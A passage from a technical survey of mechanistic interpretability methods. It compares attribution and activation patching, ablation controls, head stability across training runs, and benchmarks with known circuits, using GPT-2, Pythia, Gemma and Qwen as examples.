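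The factual results are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two outputs and should recover the exact effect with enough points. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, it left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of 10 didn't help (the errors were 18.5% and 17.3%). If the error came from unmeasured bends along the path, more points should have reduced it. It seems at least as likely that the gradients estimate a different quantity from the one the patch measures.

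The replacement value also affects the error. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the median error was 4.9% for resample ablation and 13.2% for zero ablation. Pythia-410M had the opposite pattern, with 13.3% for resample ablation and 9.4% for zero ablation, so zero ablation isn't always the less linear choice.

The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning sign. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two thirds of all the estimates it flagged had smaller errors. A researcher with only a few candidate heads would do better to patch them all.

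### Error and depth

Zhang and Wang don't report the error of head estimates layer by layer. Their appendices and figures contain some related measurements, with layers numbered from 0:

| Quantity | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which curvature changes during the patch | GPT-2 small | Median of 0.065 in layer 0, 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle and 0.0001 in layer 11 |
| Rate at which curvature changes during the patch | Gemma-2-2B | Medians of about 0.0001 to 0.0009 throughout, with isolated spikes in layers 3 and 7 |
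| Reliability score of the most influential quarter of heads, IOI | Pythia-410M | Highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24 |
| Average error for features of the residual stream, IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.00005 at layer 5 and 0.00067 at layer 9 |

The GPT-2 result fits the theory well, since fewer sublayers follow a later head and the response becomes smoother with every layer. But Gemma-2-2B, which has more than twice as many layers, shows no such trend. Zhang and Wang suggest that its different attention and MLP designs spread the nonlinearity more evenly, but they haven't tested this.

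Even in GPT-2, the rate of change limits only the error that remains after the curvature correction. It doesn't measure the error of the original estimate, which could be small in an early layer if the curvature there is near zero. Zhang and Wang use the trend to explain why their correction helps early and middle heads most, but a direct comparison of errors by layer would be better evidence.

In the other two rows, errors vary with depth in different ways. In Pythia-410M, the least reliable estimates were in the middle of the network, where Zhang and Wang locate the heads that perform the task. The GPT-2 estimates were for features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into more interpretable directions. Errors in these estimates were 14 times as large at layer 9 as at layer 5, but these are absolute errors, and the features at layer 9 also had larger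 effects. Depth seems to matter less than whether a head takes part in the task and how large a change the patch makes. These results are too few to support a rule for all models.

### A Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60

In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching and activation patching results had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the components with the largest effects, while Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so misordering two negligible components counts as much as misordering two important ones.

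Suppose three of a model's 100 heads have effects of 2, 3 and 4, and the gradient estimates all three exactly. The other 97 have effects within 0.01 of zero, and its estimates rank them in random order. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99, but the Spearman correlation averages about 0.09. The Llama figures probably reflect a milder version of this pattern.

Zhang and Wang found the same contrast between sizes and ranks. For the GPT-2 features, estimates and real effects had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9996. For whole heads, they used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair. Tau ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the IOI task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.35 means the gradient put about two thirds of pairs in the right order, compared with half for random guessing.

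The curvature correction hardly changed these overall rankings, even where it greatly reduced the errors in estimated effect size. It helped most with heads near a cut-off. On the IOI task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 80% of the ten most important heads, and the corrected estimates recovered 90%.

### Errors that recur from prompt to prompt

In a small demonstration on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error on test prompts. The method had also misjudged these components on earlier prompts, mostly in the same direction. The demonstration doesn't identify the components or their layers, so it can't show whether early heads are the problem.

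If errors recur, a researcher can measure them on some prompts and subtract them on others. Zhang and colleagues tried this on every head of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts, on the heads with the largest estimates. They averaged each measured head's error and used it to correct the estimate of that head's average effect on 100 new prompts.

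| Task | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

Only the two factual improvements and the harm to Qwen2.5 on the IOI task were statistically clear. On factual completion, they measured only 13% of the heads in one model and 18% in the other, which fits the idea that a few heads account for most of the error. The IOI failure probably occurred because they measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was large, and its error on those prompts may not represent its error on others.

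For a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues used a different correction. They patched 64 representative neurons in a layer, took the median error, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They used another 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. They averaged the results over three layers, so the results can't show an effect of depth either.

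Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence on whether the effects of heads add up. For heads in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task, they measured curvature at the clean outputs, both as the change in a head's slope when its own output changes and as the change when other heads' outputs change. They combined the curvature from all 1,151 other heads by taking the square root of the sum of squares. For the median head, the result was 77 times as large as the curvature from the head's own output. Dividing 77 by the square root of 1,151 gives a ratio of about 2.3 for a single other head. One head's influence thus depends on the state of many others, so an accurate gradient estimate for that head is little help in predicting what happens when a researcher removes several heads together.

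### What agreement with a real patch validates

All these comparisons treat the activation patching result as correct. Perfect agreement would show that a gradient can replace the intervention, but not that the intervention measures what a head contributes. In toy network (a), for example, the gradient estimate matches the patching result exactly, yet both are 40% below the direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Activation patching measures a smaller effect for a component when later ones compensate for its loss, so even a perfect approximation of it will miss such components. They expect their layer-by-layer blocking to help a little, because blocking a compensating layer removes its response from the estimate. But once the estimate includes these blocked versions, it no longer approximates the effect of a real patch.

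Comparing the gradient with a head's direct and total effects can still help identify the type of compensation. If a late head's total effect is well below its direct effect and the gradient predicts the total effect correctly, later components were probably already opposing the head in the intact model. If the gradient instead predicts a value close to the direct effect, the compensation must have grown as the patch moved further from the clean output, as it does with a backup. This comparison doesn't work for most early heads, because their direct effects are too small to serve as a baseline.

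## Evidence from controls, replication and known circuits

Even an exact patch can give a misleading result if the code removes the wrong vector, if the score is insensitive to the change, or if a head only looked important on the prompts used to find it. Juli Huang checked for these problems in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, an audit of zero ablation in GPT-2 small. In the main copying task, the model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang measured a head's effect as the drop in that word's log probability, in nats (natural-log units), when the head was zeroed.

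### Did the code remove the head?

The audit began with a fault in existing code. In GPT-2 small, each head's result vector has 64 values, so the twelve stacked results of a layer have 768, the same number as the residual stream has channels. It therefore seems natural to remove the first head by zeroing the first 64 channels of the attention layer's output. But each of those channels already mixes all twelve heads, so instead of $W_O^h z_h$ the faulty code removes

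$$P_h \sum_{k=1}^{12} W_O^k z_k$$

where $P_h$ keeps 64 of the 768 channels and sets the rest to zero. This deletes a slice of all twelve heads' outputs and leaves most of head $h$'s own output in place.

The two methods gave almost unrelated results. The effects they measured across the 144 heads had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads, as would happen 84% of the time with unrelated rankings. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

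A researcher looking at which layers matter may not notice this fault. The twelve slices add up to the layer's whole output, and so do the twelve head outputs, apart from a constant bias. If later layers responded linearly, both methods would give each layer about the same total and disagree only about the heads within it. Huang's code includes short automated tests that catch the fault. They check that the ablation changes only the requested head's 64 values before the projection, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

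### Scores that cannot move

GPT-2 small copied the fourth word correctly on 99.5% of prompts but got none of 200 simple additions right, so ablation can't lower its accuracy on the additions. Accuracy on the copying task falls only if the ablation makes another word the most probable. If the correct word's probability drops from 90% to 55%, accuracy stays the same, although the log probability falls by 0.49 nats. Huang therefore ranked heads by log probability. This choice matters most for heads with modest effects, which include many late heads because of compensation.

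A graded score doesn't make every task informative, though. The average log probability on the additions was −7.44 nats, so GPT-2 gave the right answer a probability of about 0.06%. An ablation on this task can only change the probability of an answer the model wasn't going to give. *MIB* holds that a model should generally be able to perform a task before researchers analyse how it does so. In its tests, GPT-2 small scored 0% on addition and 10% on subtraction, and the benchmark compares circuits in that model only on the IOI task.

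### Held-out prompts and matched heads

The largest of 144 measurements tend to be overestimates. Even if no head had any effect, the top five would average about 2.2 standard errors above zero. Huang therefore chose the top five heads on 100 prompts and measured their effects on 100 others. The heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, so four are in the first two layers.

On the new prompts, zeroing one of these heads lowered the correct word's log probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data (Spearman correlation 0.974). Both halves came from the same template and word list, so this replication rules out luck in the choice of prompts but doesn't show that the heads matter as much in ordinary text.

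To judge whether 0.412 is large, Huang compared it with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets matched by layer. Each matched set had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, and left out the selected heads.

| Heads | Mean effect on new prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of the control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads from any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
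| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set did as much damage as the selected heads, so p = 0.001 for each comparison, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

Layer matching is necessary because the average effect of a head depends on its layer. Suppose every head in layer 0 had an effect of 0.3 and every other head had none. Any five layer-0 heads would then have a larger effect than almost every random set of five heads from the whole model, even though every other head in layer 0 has the same effect. They would have no advantage over layer-matched sets, which would also contain only layer-0 heads.

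GPT-2 small has a milder version of this pattern. The two control averages are close, but the random sets can include the five selected heads, which account for about half of the summed effect of all 144 heads. Without those five, the average effect per head is only about 0.015 nats. The unselected heads in layers 0, 1 and 11, weighted as in the matched sets, therefore average about three times that.

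### A replicated effect that isn't specific

A head can also score higher than others in its layer because the whole model relies on it, whatever the task. To test this, Huang zeroed the same five heads on the additions and subtracted the damage there from the damage on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the damage on the additions was 0.273 nats, two thirds of the damage on copying. Zeroing an average head did only about 0.018 nats of damage on the additions.

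About 8% of random sets had a difference between the tasks at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the effect on copying was again larger than in both sets of controls. But the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and its p-value rose to 0.274.

Early heads should produce this pattern. A head in layer 0 feeds 23 later sublayers, which carry out everything the model can do, so removing it can cause large, repeatable damage that has little to do with any one task. The top five didn't include 5.5 or 6.9, the induction heads from the IOI circuit, even though induction heads continue repeated sequences. Perhaps other induction heads compensated for their removal, while nothing could replace the early heads' output.

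The result is too weak to support a general rule about early heads. The specificity figure is an average over five heads, one of them in the last layer, and GPT-2 can't do the comparison task. In DistilGPT2, three of the five selected heads were also in layer 0, yet the effect was specific. The heads lowered the log probability on copying by 0.586 nats, and the difference between the tasks was 0.492 (p = 0.001). Early heads can evidently be specific to a task, but an effect that replicates and exceeds that of layer-matched controls doesn't establish that they are. Huang therefore doesn't claim that the five heads compute the copying.

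### Heads selected for writing the answer

Selecting heads by how strongly they write towards the answer risks circularity. Removing such a head lowers the answer's score almost by construction, so the drop is poor evidence that the head retrieves anything. Gema and colleagues scored heads by their contribution from the relevant passage minus their contribution from the rest of the text, and used the bottom of the ranking as a control. They say these bottom heads add to the answer's score mainly from irrelevant positions. Removing them did about as little damage as removing random heads, whereas it should also have ruined the answers if writing strongly towards the answer were enough to make a head's removal harmful.

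One weakness of the control is that a head also gets a negative score if it reads the relevant passage and lowers the answer's score, as a copy suppression head would. The long texts make this explanation for a negative score more likely. For a 20-token passage in a 3,000-token text, the method divides the contribution from everywhere else by 149 before comparing the two, so irrelevant positions must contribute a very large total to produce a strongly negative score. Removing suppressing heads should do no harm even if the circularity objection is right. A stricter control would use only heads whose total contribution to the answer is positive and as large as that of the top heads.

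Their evidence for specificity is better than that from GPT-2 because their models could do the comparison tasks. Removing the top heads severely damaged retrieval from long texts but left factual recall and simple arithmetic close to normal. Retrieval also got worse on texts that weren't used to select the heads. Removing the top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Most of the top-scoring heads in that model are in late layers, which fits the idea that late heads serve fewer tasks, but a group of 50 heads is hard to compare with single heads in GPT-2.

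In Gemma-3-12B, the score picked several heads in layer 0 that single-head patching did not. Gema and colleagues give two possible explanations but can't tell which is right. Later MLPs may cancel what these heads write before it reaches the output. Or the heads may contribute to the output, with parallel routes compensating when a researcher changes only one head.

### Pairing removal with replacement

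Two tests that fail for different reasons are more convincing together than either is alone. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols and measured its preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". The count effect, $\Delta$, is the change in the logit difference between the two words when strings with 50 Bs and 150 Cs are compared to strings with 150 Bs and 50 Cs.

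They then intervened on a set of heads at the final position in two ways. Zeroing the heads' outputs leaves a count effect of $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$. Replacing the outputs with their average under the other count moves the model's preference by some amount $\Gamma$ towards what that count would normally produce. The two scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

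with recovery averaged over both directions of replacement. A perfect result on either test is 1.

Using both tests helps because heads at different depths tend to fail different ones. Suppose every later layer depends on an early head that writes the same vector whatever the count. Removing the head may stop the model from responding to the symbols, which gives a removal score near 1. Replacing its output with the output from a different count changes nothing, so its recovery score is 0. A late head with a backup can have a low removal score and a high recovery score, because the backup preserves the count effect when the head is removed but may stay inactive when the head is present and writing the wrong signal.

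When the Bs came first in the string, Li and colleagues needed only one head to get a removal score of 0.91 and a recovery score of 0.97, but the count effect it accounted for was small, at 0.24 logits. For three other orders, with effects of 1.7 to 3.2 logits, they used 3 to 12 heads and got removal scores of 0.66 to 0.92. Random heads from the same layers removed at most 7% of the effect on average.

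They also tested whether such heads matter for ordinary language. They chose eight heads using only symbol strings with yes/no answers. They then zeroed those heads while the model read reports that, for example, an item was open or closed, and judged which state more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. Heads can therefore matter on prompts very different from those used to find them. But the interventions changed only the final position, so an early-layer head that acts at an earlier token would score poorly on both tests.

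### Stability across training runs

A claim that passes all these tests may still be true of only one trained model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied whether the same heads appear when the same architecture is retrained from a different random start. They trained 24 small architectures, with two, four or eight layers, 50 times each. They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each of two optimizers. They compared each head's attention weights on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match. A head's stability is the cosine similarity of that match, averaged over the other runs.

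Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, stability was lowest 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights in a separate step, made heads in the deeper models more stable and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, so different runs may divide similar work among different heads.

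The measure is based only on where a head attends, not on what it writes. Heads in the same layer also resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers. This makes a close match easier to find there, whether or not the matching head has the same function.

Unstable heads seemed to matter more in deeper layers. Bali and colleagues zeroed each head, measured how much the model's prediction error rose, and correlated this rise with stability among the heads of each layer. The trend across layers was negative, and in later layers, removing the heads that varied most between runs tended to raise the error more than removing their layer peers. The researchers describe the individual correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each is based on few heads. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in magnitude with 12 heads in a layer, or about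 0.71 with eight.

Instability of this kind limits how far a claim generalizes, because a correct description of one head may have no counterpart in the next training run. It is different from measurement error. Huang ran every experiment twice and got identical results, and the effect of head 5.5 in the released GPT-2 small does not depend on how other training runs turn out. The two problems also vary differently with depth. Heads in the first layer were the most stable in that eight-layer model, yet their ablation effects are among the hardest to tie to a task, so a researcher could find the same layer-0 head in every run and misinterpret it the same way each time.

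### Models with known circuits

Controls can't show whether a head belongs to the true circuit, because nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with circuits they chose in advance, 85 based on programs written for the Tracr compiler and one on a simplified IOI circuit. During training, they replaced the output of a component in the circuit with its output from another prompt, and penalized the transformer unless its answer changed as the program's would. They also replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit, and penalized any change in the answer.

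Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that mean ablation affected these models' answers only when applied to components in the circuit, whereas zero ablation of components outside it also had an effect. They concede that the circuits may not be perfectly clean, but the models' training allows outside components to write a constant that the rest of the model relies on, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. Removing such constants could also explain part of the general damage from ablating GPT-2's early heads, since Huang used only zero ablation.

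Known circuits also make it possible to grade search methods. *MIB* includes an IOI model of this kind, and its scores give the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
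| Attribution patching of each connection | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching of each connection, integrated gradients (best version) | 0.81 |

Real patches did worse than chance, which is surprising, especially as they found the best IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. *MIB* suggests that it may have used too few examples, and that ablating connections separately may not predict the effect of ablating many together. A score well below 0.5 also means that the ranking was informative but reversed, possibly because of something in the set-up. In the other benchmark, by contrast, a search based on real interventions did not differ significantly from the gradient method that averages over several points, and both did much better than a single gradient.

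Neither comparison tests depth, because each combines all layers into one score. The IOI model in *InterpBench* also assigns each role to a whole layer, so researchers can't use it to check a claim about one head. A more serious limitation is that training penalizes a model if its answer recovers after an intervention on the circuit. This discourages the compensation that makes depth matter, so a method that ignores backups could still get a perfect score.

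In *MIB*, the measure of circuit size depends on depth because including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections. If a head has one connection to each later head, each later MLP and the output, a layer-0 head in GPT-2 small has 145 connections and a last-layer head has two. A single layer-0 head accounts for about 1.25% of all connections in the model, which exceeds the four smallest of the ten circuit sizes tested. The benchmark therefore puts methods that select whole heads at a disadvantage when the important heads are in early layers.

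Newer work puts more emphasis on consistency. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that successful approaches in a competition based on the benchmark included combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, keeps the components that recur in a chosen share of the circuits, and tests the result on 200 new prompts. Consistency is a sensible requirement, but an early head that matters for all text would easily meet it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, and concerns that results from synthetic models may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

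### Auditing three heads in GPT-2 small

The claim under test is that early head 0.10 helps the model copy repeated words. The hook was correct, the score was sensitive, and the five-head group containing 0.10 beat layer-matched controls on new prompts. The most important remaining check is whether the head's effect is specific to repeated words. A researcher could test this by ablating head 0.10 alone on ordinary text and on tasks that GPT-2 small does well, such as IOI, using resample ablation instead of zeros. Similar damage everywhere would mean the head supplies something general, whereas damage concentrated on repeated words would make the copying claim much more plausible.

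Head 4.11 is in the fifth of twelve layers. On the IOI task, it is thought to copy information about "John" to the next token, where the induction heads can use it. Attribution patching badly underestimates this head's effect, so a researcher should use activation patching instead. Activation patching still doesn't show how the head influences the answer, which is the main thing to check. The head's direct effect on the output doesn't show this either, because the head writes to a token before the one where the model predicts the answer.

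A researcher could patch the head twice, once letting all later components respond and once holding induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 at their clean outputs. If the account is right, holding them should remove most of the effect. A claim about GPT-2-style models in general would also need tests on other training runs, because the head is at the edge of the region where Bali and colleagues found the least stable heads.

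Ablating name mover 9.9 can make the head look too weak, because later components make up for most of the loss. Layer-matched controls help little here, because they guard against crediting a head with too much. The most important check in this case is to repeat the ablation with the backup heads removed or held at their clean outputs.

Backup heads matter much less for head 11.0, the only late head that Huang selected, because no later head can compensate for its removal. Its direct effect should therefore account for most of the damage. It is still unclear whether the head writes information about the repeated word or nearly the same vector on every prompt. Mean ablation would help to settle this.
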